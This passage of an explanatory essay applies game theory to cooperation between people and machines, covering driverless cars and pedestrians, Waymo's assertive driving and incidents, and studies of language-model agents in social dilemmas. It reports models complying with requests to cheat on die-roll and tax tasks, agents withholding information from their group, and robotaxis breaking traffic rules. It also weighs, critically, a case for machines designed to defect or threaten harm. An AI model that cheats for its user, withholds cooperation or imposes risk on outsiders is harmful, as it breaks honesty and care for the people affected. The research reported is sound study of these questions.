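Suppose a pedestrian would lose ten seconds by waiting for a car to pass, and would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid being hit. Crossing in front of the car then makes sense only if fewer than one driver in 100,000 would fail to stop. Some human drivers are drunk or distracted, so on most streets people wait even where they have the right of way. If they know that a car will always stop, they always cross, and the car is delayed each time.

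The argument assumes that the car has room to brake and that pedestrians recognize it as driverless. The Drive points out that recognizing driverless cars may be hard while they are rare. A pedestrian who cannot tell them apart from other cars has to go by the average risk across all cars, which a few driverless ones barely change.

Pedestrians gain when driverless cars are sure to brake for them, but the passengers lose time. Millard-Ball suggests in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that city centres could become places for walking and cycling. Driverless cars may also delay each other, because one can safely cut in front of another that is sure to brake. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another of his scenarios, in which people keep driving themselves because a human driver still has the advantage at the crosswalk.

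### Insisting, signalling and rules

A designer could instead make the car occasionally insist on going first. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled two road users who approach the same point and repeatedly choose between slowing down and keeping their speed. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. If position is the only signal of intent, the best strategy for both must leave some chance of a collision, because otherwise neither would have a reason to yield.

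With the figures above, pedestrians would start to wait once the car failed to stop for more than one in 100,000 of them. At that rate, a fleet that met a million such pedestrians a day would have to be ready to drive on about ten times a day. Fewer people would be hit if pedestrians learned to wait, but the threat works only if the cars would in fact drive on.

The catalyst effect has the same difficulty, because it works only if people who refuse to yield sometimes clash with a defecting machine. A clash means losing a few points in a laboratory, but on a street it means an injury, and the pedestrian suffers nearly all of it.

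Nobody plans the threat that a human driver will fail to stop, but a designer would have to program that failure into a driverless car. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberately provoking crashes unethical and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often, such as sounding its horn or coming uncomfortably close. The legal status of even these penalties is unclear, and engineers have almost no precedent for designing systems that harm the public on purpose.

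A car could also refuse to yield but always brake in time. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) describes a driving-simulator study in which a car sometimes refused to yield at an intersection, but made an emergency stop if the human driver didn't stop either. This removes the intended collision, but drivers then risk only a delay and a fright, and the threat should weaken as they learn that the car always brakes.

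Signals can help when both sides mainly want to know who will go first. They have less effect on who gets to go first when both want to, because people have little reason to heed a light that means "I am not stopping" if they know the car will stop.

Traffic law can settle who goes first without a threat from the car. In the snowdrift game that Karpus and colleagues gave their participants, each side averages 60 points if a rule gives each priority half the time and both obey it, compared with 40 at the equilibrium without a rule. Neither gains by breaking the rule as long as the other follows it. A car that goes first when it has priority is therefore doing its part in a cooperative arrangement, even though it makes someone else wait.

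People still have to follow the rule when they know the car will stop. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist who can wait at a zebra crossing, walk the bike across or ride across. The cyclist always rides across when the car is driverless. This follows almost directly from the payoffs they chose, which make stopping the better option for the car even when the cyclist waits.

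In the paper's next version of the game, cars have priority and anyone who crosses in front of one is fined, so the cyclist waits and the car drives on. This result assumes that every offender pays. In the paper's example, riding in front of a stopping car is worth 20 to the cyclist before the fine, waiting is worth 15 and the fine is 15, so the fine deters cyclists only if more than a third of offenders pay it. With weaker enforcement, the encounter becomes a game of chicken again.

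Planners could also put up fences and remove crosswalks, as Millard-Ball notes. That would keep the cars moving quickly, but people on foot would have to take longer routes.

### Do people take advantage of driverless cars?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested this with an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). A participant and a driverless car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends 20 times, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per crossing, minus one cent for every two seconds the crossing took.

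For 18 participants, the car always backed off if they took the bridge out of turn. For another 37, it played tit-for-tat: it backed off and honked, then punished them in the next round by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds, which left them with about 2 cents.

About 85 per cent of participants took the bridge out of turn at least once. Of these, all 16 who faced the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the car that retaliated. Most participants with the cautious car knew they were not driving fairly. Only 32 per cent called their own driving fair, while 91 per cent called the car's fair.

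Retaliation worked here because the car met the same person again straight away. Real cars seldom do, and one that blocked a bridge would also hold up everyone behind the offender. The honking may also have contributed, but Cooper and colleagues did not test it separately. They also calculated that if people responded in their own best interests, the car would earn the most by taking the bridge first every time, so a designer who cared only about the car's owner would build a car that defects.

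*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, by Rakshit Soni and Charles Fox, reports the first test of a real vehicle that sometimes insists on going first. Each of the 27 participants crossed the car's path 20 times, and the car set its speed using the model of Fox and colleagues. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested moments and the car won 43 per cent. These shares are weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept the contests even by moving the car's starting point closer after each loss and farther away after each win. The experiment also lacked a comparison car that always yielded.

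The participants became more likely to yield as they got closer to the car, as the model predicts. But they chose as though a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds. The car moved at 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could stop it. There were three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing that person. Camara and Fox review earlier virtual-reality experiments in which participants could experience a simulated collision and behaved as though avoiding one were worth almost any delay. People may therefore push in front of a harmless laboratory vehicle far more readily than in front of a car at normal speed.

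There is less evidence from real streets. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video study as signs that pedestrians may exploit cautious vehicles once they understand them, but neither shows how often this would happen in a city full of driverless cars.

### How driving assistance changed reciprocity between people

A machine that prevents collisions can also change how people treat one another. In the single-lane experiment introduced earlier, Shirado and colleagues had 300 people in pairs drive small robot cars over the internet for ten rounds. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost 75 per cent of their speed and so earned less.

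Some pairs drove manually. Others had auto-braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle, or auto-steering, which swerved at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

| Assistance | Rounds in which one driver gave way, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
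| Auto-braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Auto-steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Auto-braking gave people time to work out who would yield, but left the decision to them. Auto-steering removed the reason to yield, because two drivers who both go straight no longer crash. Each earns b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. As long as c* is no greater than c, the cost of swerving by hand, a driver never does worse by going straight.

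Shirado and colleagues call the resulting game a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't meet the definition used here, because two drivers who both go straight earn at least as much as two who both swerve. Taking turns is still better for the pair if c* is more than half of c.

People earned more without reciprocity. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with auto-steering earned 65.4 cents a round, 17 per cent more than the 55.8 cents earned by drivers without assistance, even though cooperation collapsed. Drivers with auto-steering also earned more than those who managed to take turns. But drivers were more satisfied with partners who gave way, regardless of how much they themselves had earned.

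When the experimenters switched auto-steering off after five rounds, drivers still did not give way noticeably more in the remaining five, even though they could crash head-on again. Only 15 pairs were in this condition, and five rounds may be too few to rebuild a norm. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, again found that AI assistance made people more self-centred, even though more realistic settings encouraged reciprocity.

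### How Waymo made its cars more assertive

Robotaxis run by Waymo no longer always give way to other drivers. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

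Some of this is assertive driving within the rules. A car that moves off promptly when its turn comes takes nothing from anyone else, and its predictability helps others. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. That may be legal, but it resembles the milder penalties Camara and Fox discuss, since it can unsettle someone who has done nothing wrong.

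Driverless cars have also broken traffic rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. MotorBiscuit reports that the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and that schools in Austin counted 19 violations. Rules like these protect people who rely on others to stop, so a car that breaks them to save time is defecting.

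Ludwick's own example lies in between. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not block traffic either. Waymos now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as many people would. This is defection only if the car makes oncoming drivers brake.

The safety record cannot show whether driverless cars cooperate more often than they defect. By late 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than for human drivers. This is strong evidence that assertive cars need not be dangerous. But in a snowdrift game, a defector who meets only cooperators never crashes, so crash figures leave out the burden on people who brake or step back to avoid a collision. To measure that burden, a city would have to count how often other road users give way to the cars despite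 having priority.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026 over their conduct there, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 6 November, a Waymo had tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while others cleared debris (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). In another incident, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

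Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It also recalled its cars for a software update to correct how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

None of these reports attributes the incidents to the more assertive settings. A car that enters a closed lane may have failed to recognize the closure. The attempt to pass the patrol cars looks more like the manoeuvre around a delivery truck, but the patrol cars had stopped to hold traffic back. A designer who wants an assertive car therefore has to make sure it can tell whether something is just in the way or is there to make it wait.

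## How do language-model agents behave in social dilemmas?

Waymo chose to make its cars more assertive, but a company that deploys a *language-model agent* may never make such a choice. The agent runs on a large language model, which learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It picks a move by generating an answer to a written description of the situation, called the *prompt*. If nobody specifies how much other people's interests should count, the agent's disposition comes from its training and whatever the prompt contains.

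Researchers measure these tendencies by describing the standard games to the model in words. In most studies the model plays with copies of itself, other models or scripted players, and only a few pair it with people.

### Early models and the effect of reasoning

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4, the most capable of the three, never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round. Other early models cooperated more than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared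 with 37 per cent for humans.

Developers then introduced *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly. Each model played 100 one-shot games of each kind. In the public goods game, four players shared double the total they had contributed.

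| Developer and models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: direct | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning | Public goods: direct | Public goods: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o / o1) | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking) | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 / R1) | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking) | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

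The reasoning versions cooperated less in every row, but reasoning may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o and o1, for example, also differ in their training. The Anthropic row compares one model with and without reasoning, and it shows the smallest drops among the models that cooperated to begin with. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which made defection almost certain.

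In groups that mixed OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o over ten rounds, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. But all-o1 groups averaged only 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. An agent's owner would therefore gain by choosing o1 for a mixed group, but if every owner chose o1, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a repeated public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Conventional models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens out of 20, and reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, contributed more when it reasoned more, rising from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 12.6 at the high one.

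It did not mean higher earnings either. At the high setting, agents averaged about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Their contributions alone would have raised the average to about 47.5, but punishment reduced it by about 10.5, more than cooperation had added.

### What newer models do

Whether a model reasons no longer predicts whether it cooperates in one-shot games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and several newer models in four social dilemmas. The newer models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning, while GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers told every model to maximize its own points, so a model that defected was also following its instructions.

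Newer models do cooperate in repeated games, but how much depends on the partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. The models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. Hilbe and colleagues found a gap about half as wide when they tested students against similar programs, though with different payoffs, so these models seem to reciprocate more strongly than people do.

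Overall, each model cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, mostly because the experimenters made half the partners generous. With only generous partners, the same models would have cooperated in almost every round.

The three models differed most in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Against generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the researchers had described the partner as cooperative, but not if they had described it as competitive. GPT-5.2's behaviour here and in the one-shot games is consistent with cooperating only while the partner can still reciprocate.

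*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the widest comparison so far, covers 25 models from seven developers. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The study also records how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. We can use these rates to estimate what a person would earn per round in the prisoner's dilemma of Karpus and colleagues, assuming the models would treat people as they treated their opponents in the study.

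| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Person who always cooperates earns | Person who always defects earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 65 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 59 | 30 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 10 | 46 |

The first two models play close to tit-for-tat, so their partners do better by cooperating. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects. Llama 3.3 70B rewards defection, because it cooperates slightly more with partners who have just defected. Gemini 3 Flash is reluctant to forgive, as GPT-4 was, and almost never cooperates after a defection.

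The overall rates are less reliable than these conditional ones. The nine most capable models played only against fixed scripts, with one trial for each combination of game and script, while the cheaper models also played each other. Part of the gap between large and small models could therefore come from the difference in opponents.

Models' tendency to cooperate also changes from one version to the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that updates its agent to a newer model may unintentionally change how cooperative the agent is.

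### Games with people

In the experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine*, most of the 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, and the rest played with each other. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds without chatting and in 84 per cent after a single chat before the first round. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point over a single chat.

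GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine in ten games and then played roughly tit-for-tat. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first, and GPT-5.2 then punished for longer than people do. In other games, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round when it was known in advance, but in these games nobody knew which round would be the last.

People who could chat with their partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, so the experiment found no machine penalty. But it did not include human pairs who could not chat, so we cannot tell whether conversation removed a penalty or whether there would have been none without it.

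*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which a GPT model cooperated at high rates with an anonymous person in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Newer models defect against one another in such games, but this does not show that they would defect against people, because the difference could come from the partner or the instructions rather than the model.

### How reliably can a designer set the disposition?

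The easiest way to give an agent a disposition is to write it into the prompt. This often works. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to play a cooperative character, and the agents nearly always cooperated. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two models that had always cooperated stopped cooperating entirely when given a self-interested persona.

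Agents told to serve the group can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximize the group's total revenue. Each copy needed information that the others held and could send without any loss to themselves. Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed. Groups running o3-mini completed 50 per cent, and those running the more capable o3 completed only 17 per cent.

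To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, o3 and o3-mini both completed over 90 per cent of the possible tasks. When software made the requests and the models only had to answer, both completed less than 20 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models withheld information. That conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini, which had answered about 95 per cent of requests in ordinary runs and may have struggled with a much larger number. Models that had withheld information did better when they received a small bonus for each piece they sent.

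Asking a model to reason in writing can also make it cooperate less, but this doesn't hold for every model or game. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, telling models to reason step by step cut the cooperation of one model, Qwen3-8B, by 99 percentage points. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares models with and without written reasoning when they can see up to 80 past rounds. Reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation by 93 points in a trust game, but highly capable models often cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, with or without it.

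A designer also controls what the agent is told about its partner. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated in 62 per cent of rounds with partners described as cooperative and in 42 per cent with partners described as competitive. Both groups of partners played the same mix of strategies. The partners' facial expressions, which had influenced older models, made no overall difference.

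Language models can cooperate less when they see more of a game's history. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of small open-weight models play each other for 200 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. They compared each original model, trained on general text, with later versions that its developer had trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after further training.

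This later training does not necessarily make models selfish. In the donation game, the original models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, however large the benefit was relative to the cost. The models were told to aim for high long-run earnings, and the later versions may just have been better at following that instruction.

Developers can also train an agent on the games themselves. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns an agent more, made initially cooperative models opportunistic. Rewarding an agent for the group's total payoff would encourage cooperation but could make the agent easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma of Karpus and colleagues, for example, cooperating adds 40 points to the pair's total whatever the partner does, so training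 this way with partners that don't adapt would produce an agent that always cooperates. The 2025 paper instead adapts a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes account of how a partner learns. The method raised collective payoffs in three games while still protecting the agents from greedy partners.

Antisocial training in one agent can also harm its whole group. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained models on descriptions of AI users and had groups of five agents share a fishery. Four ordinary agents could sustain the fish stock for 12 months, but no group did so when its fifth agent had antisocial training.

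A designer who can't rely on the agents' dispositions may be able to increase cooperation by changing the rules of the game. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested earned 7 in one-shot games. They earned 59 when they met the same partner repeatedly and 80 when they could sign binding contracts about payments. When their partners changed but they could see each partner's record, they earned only between 23 and 32.

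### How much does wording matter?

Small changes in wording can alter behaviour as much as a deliberate instruction. Bin Tareaf compared changes of form, such as listing the two moves in a different order, with changes of content, such as a new persona. Changes of form significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, but some effects of form were large. Swapping the order of the moves cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1.

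The way a game is described also affects how often models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates from published results for three models in four games that describing a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by 31 percentage points when the payoffs are the same. The labels on the moves can also carry a moral judgement. One prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) replaces "Defect" with "Exploit the other person for personal gain". A model that responds to such wording is not necessarily making a mistake, since people also treat friends and business partners differently, but responding to the order of a list is harder to defend.

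Bin Tareaf tested small models, and larger ones may behave more consistently. Affonso planned to vary cover stories and personalities across the 25 models but did not do so at scale, so the size of these effects in the most capable models is still uncertain.

### What a developer would have to measure

Before calling an agent cooperative, a developer should report how it responds to different partners, because its average cooperation rate depends on who they are. The developer should test the agent's opening move, its response to a cooperator, its response to a single defection followed by cooperation, and its behavior in a round it knows is the last. The partners should include other models, people, and a group with at least one persistent defector. Tests using only copies of the same agent would miss the kind of collapse that occurred in the fishery.

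The agent should also play games in which cooperating is always the most profitable move. An agent that defects there has misunderstood the game or is following a habit. The older models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time in such a game, while the newer ones always cooperated. Without this check, a developer could mistake confusion for selfishness, or mistake a habit of choosing the move called "cooperate" for goodwill. A model's written explanations can't replace the check, because they may not reflect how it reached its choice.

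Developers should run each test with several wordings, both orders of the moves, short and long histories, and the prompt the agent will have when deployed. They should publish the lowest cooperation rate along with the average. They should also run each test enough times, since ten runs without a defection are still compatible with a true defection rate of about 26 per cent. Dispositions shift between versions, so developers need to test again after every model update.

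Games are only a proxy for the agent's real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that models' behaviour in games predicts how well teams of models perform on scientific tasks, but those teams contain no people. The developer of an agent that will deal with the public would need to run trials in which people know they are dealing with an AI, and record what those people earn as well as how often the agent cooperates.

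## Whose interests should the machine serve, and may it be built to defect?

A developer who can reliably control how cooperative an agent is must still decide whose interests it should serve. Most owners would want their agents to serve their own interests. That can work well for one owner, but if every owner does the same, they can all end up worse off.

### The owners' dilemma

Suppose two companies each send a machine to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used. Each company decides beforehand whether its machine will cooperate or defect, and that decision is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A defecting machine earns its owner 100 points instead of 70 against a cooperating rival, and 30 instead of 0 against a defecting one. Defecting earns 30 points more either way, so both companies choose it and get 30 each, although they would have got 70 each if both machines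 had cooperated.

A company with many machines has more reason to make them cooperate, because they often meet one another. If it builds them all to cooperate with everyone rather than defect against everyone, a machine gains 40 points when it meets another of the company's machines and loses 30 when it meets anyone else. The company comes out ahead if more than three sevenths (about 43 per cent) of its machines' encounters are with each other. It would do even better with machines that cooperate only with each other, but those machines would defect against everyone else.

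Repeated play can also change the owners' choice. The table shows what a company earns over ten rounds if it can choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection.

| Own machine | Rival plays tit-for-tat | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 700 | 270 |
| Always defect | 370 | 300 |

These payoffs form a stag hunt. Tit-for-tat is the better choice for a company if there is more than a one-in-twelve chance that its rival has chosen it, so a few early adopters could lead the rest to choose it too. This solution isn't available for machines that meet strangers only once.

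In a snowdrift game, the owners' problem partly corrects itself. Once enough machines defect, an owner earns more with one that cooperates.

### What people ask their machines to do

The owners' dilemma assumes that owners want as much as they can get. In experiments, what people ask for depends heavily on the situation and on how they give their instructions.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues had groups of six try to avert a shared loss. Each member started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance that they all lost everything.

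Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each person chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and 7 of 8 when people configured their own programs. With so few groups, the improvement could easily be due to chance, but it is consistent with the programs people made, since only 8 per cent of those who configured one made it never contribute.

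Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because an owner who feels betrayed halfway through can't make the program hold back contributions. They also cite earlier experiments in which people acted more fairly through machines than directly, but were just as fair when they simply wrote down their moves in advance. Planning ahead may therefore matter more than using a machine. But in other studies they cite, people designed more selfish agents for negotiations.

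Delegation had drawbacks too. Earnings varied more between participants than when people played for themselves, and most participants said they would rather make their own decisions next time.

People were much less scrupulous in a task where cheating put none of their own money at risk. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants 1 to 6 cents per die roll, depending on the number they reported. About 95 per cent of those who reported ten rolls themselves were honest. When participants had to tell a program what to report for each possible roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. The share fell to about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train the program, and to about 15 per cent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

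A developer who offers owners a profit setting should therefore expect more defection than one who makes them state what the machine will do. The setting lets owners benefit from cheating without asking for it. Owners who choose a machine by its record may also favour defectors. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

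Human agents also refuse many dishonest requests that machines may carry out. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may comply less.

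### When people and machines share a risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also formed 16 groups, each with three people and three programs from groups that had succeeded. Eleven reached the target, about the same proportion as among all-human groups. However, people in the successful mixed groups made large contributions more often than people in successful all-human groups.

The payoffs may help explain this. Suppose the other five members pay 20 units each over the game, leaving the group 20 short. A member who pays the missing 20 keeps 20, while one who pays nothing keeps 4 on average. But if the others have covered the full 120, a member who pays nothing keeps all 40. As in a snowdrift game, a member gains by making up the others' shortfall, and by paying nothing when they have given enough.

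*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models how people might adapt to such groups over time. In the one-shot version, at least three of six players must each give up a tenth of their money to avoid the risk of losing everything. People imitate those who earn more, while machines cooperate with a fixed probability.

When the risk was high and three of the six players were machines, people cooperated a great deal if the machines rarely did, and hardly at all if the machines usually did. In groups with two machines, the machines could not reach the target by themselves, so people kept cooperating and most groups succeeded however the machines behaved. With four machines, people stopped cooperating altogether. Cooperative machines could make groups less successful because people relied on them too much. When the risk was low, machines made groups more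 successful and barely changed how much people cooperated.

This apparent catalyst effect depends on the comparison. People grouped with uncooperative machines cooperated more than people in groups of six humans, but adding such machines to a group of three or four people did not change how much those people cooperated. The increase came from having fewer people to share the same task, so leaving the machines' places empty would have had the same effect.

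### What developers tell their models about outsiders

Companies that make language models publish rules for how the models should treat people other than their users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the company's intentions for its model, Claude. It distinguishes Claude's *principals* from others. Claude acts on behalf of its principals and should give weight to their instructions, while it should only take the interests of others into account.

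In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side, but not to represent that side's interests. How Claude should treat other AI agents depends partly on how they behave. It should be courteous if they are, and may treat them with suspicion if they act with ill intent.

Honesty places a firmer limit on what Claude may do for a principal. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, although it may keep its opinions to itself. They argue that Claude is in an "unusually repeated game", because it deals with so many people that a lie in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

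These rules allow some defection in social dilemmas, because an agent that silently chooses the selfish move in a one-shot game hasn't lied to anyone. They would exclude an agent that promises to cooperate while planning to defect, since that promise is a lie.

OpenAI's guidance has a similar structure. Its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the company's rules around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support people's own agency, and show care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

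When a user can gain at an outsider's expense, faithfulness to the user's intent favours the selfish move, while harm minimization and care count against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. One difficult case is a routine purchase in which the user could gain a little by treating the seller badly.

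Published rules also describe only how a developer intends its AI to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the rules it has published, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit them.

### The case for a machine that defects

Neither company proposes that a model should defect to make other people more cooperative. The argument for doing so comes from the snowdrift game. In Guo and colleagues' example, each machine that always defects leads about 0.7 more people to cooperate, until everyone cooperates. The machine needs no memory and no information about the people it meets, and nobody has to pay rewards or catch offenders. A city that wants drivers to give way more often might see such machines as a cheap alternative to enforcement.

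However, people's earnings don't rise, as calculated earlier, and neither does the share of players who give way to them. The argument therefore needs a reason to value cooperation by people more than cooperation by machines. A benefit to bystanders isn't enough if they would also benefit from machines giving way, because the machines' defections would cancel the gain.

Habit could be a reason to build a machine that defects. If people who often give way become more considerate in the rest of their lives, the machine could do good that the game's payoffs leave out. Nobody has shown that people change in this way.

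### Five objections

One objection is that defecting machines burden people who already cooperate. When there are 40 such machines per 100 people, someone who has always given way drops from 0.857 to 0.755 points per encounter, despite having done nothing wrong. A supporter can reply that people who push on lose even more, dropping to 0.612, and that everyone earns 0.857 again once they all give way.

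The reply holds on average, but it assumes that everyone meets machines equally often. Once everyone cooperates, a courier who meets machines in half of their encounters earns 0.75, while someone who never meets one earns 1. The people who meet machines most often would bear the losses from an improvement that mostly benefits others.

Defecting machines also influence people who never agreed to be influenced. Supporters could point out that nobody individually consents to speed bumps or traffic light timing either. A city council that openly approved the machines after a public debate would have much the same authority to use them.

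But a speed bump slows everyone, including its owner, while a defecting machine gains from those who yield to it. A council could correct that by taking the machine's earnings for public use, but the harm the machine has to threaten would be harder to justify. Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend that researchers who use hidden bots keep interventions to a minimum and ensure the bots do nothing unusual or harmful. That standard would be hard for a catalyst to meet, since it works by making clashes more likely for people who don't yield.

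Concealment is a further problem, because the machines change how people treat one another only if nobody can tell which players are machines.

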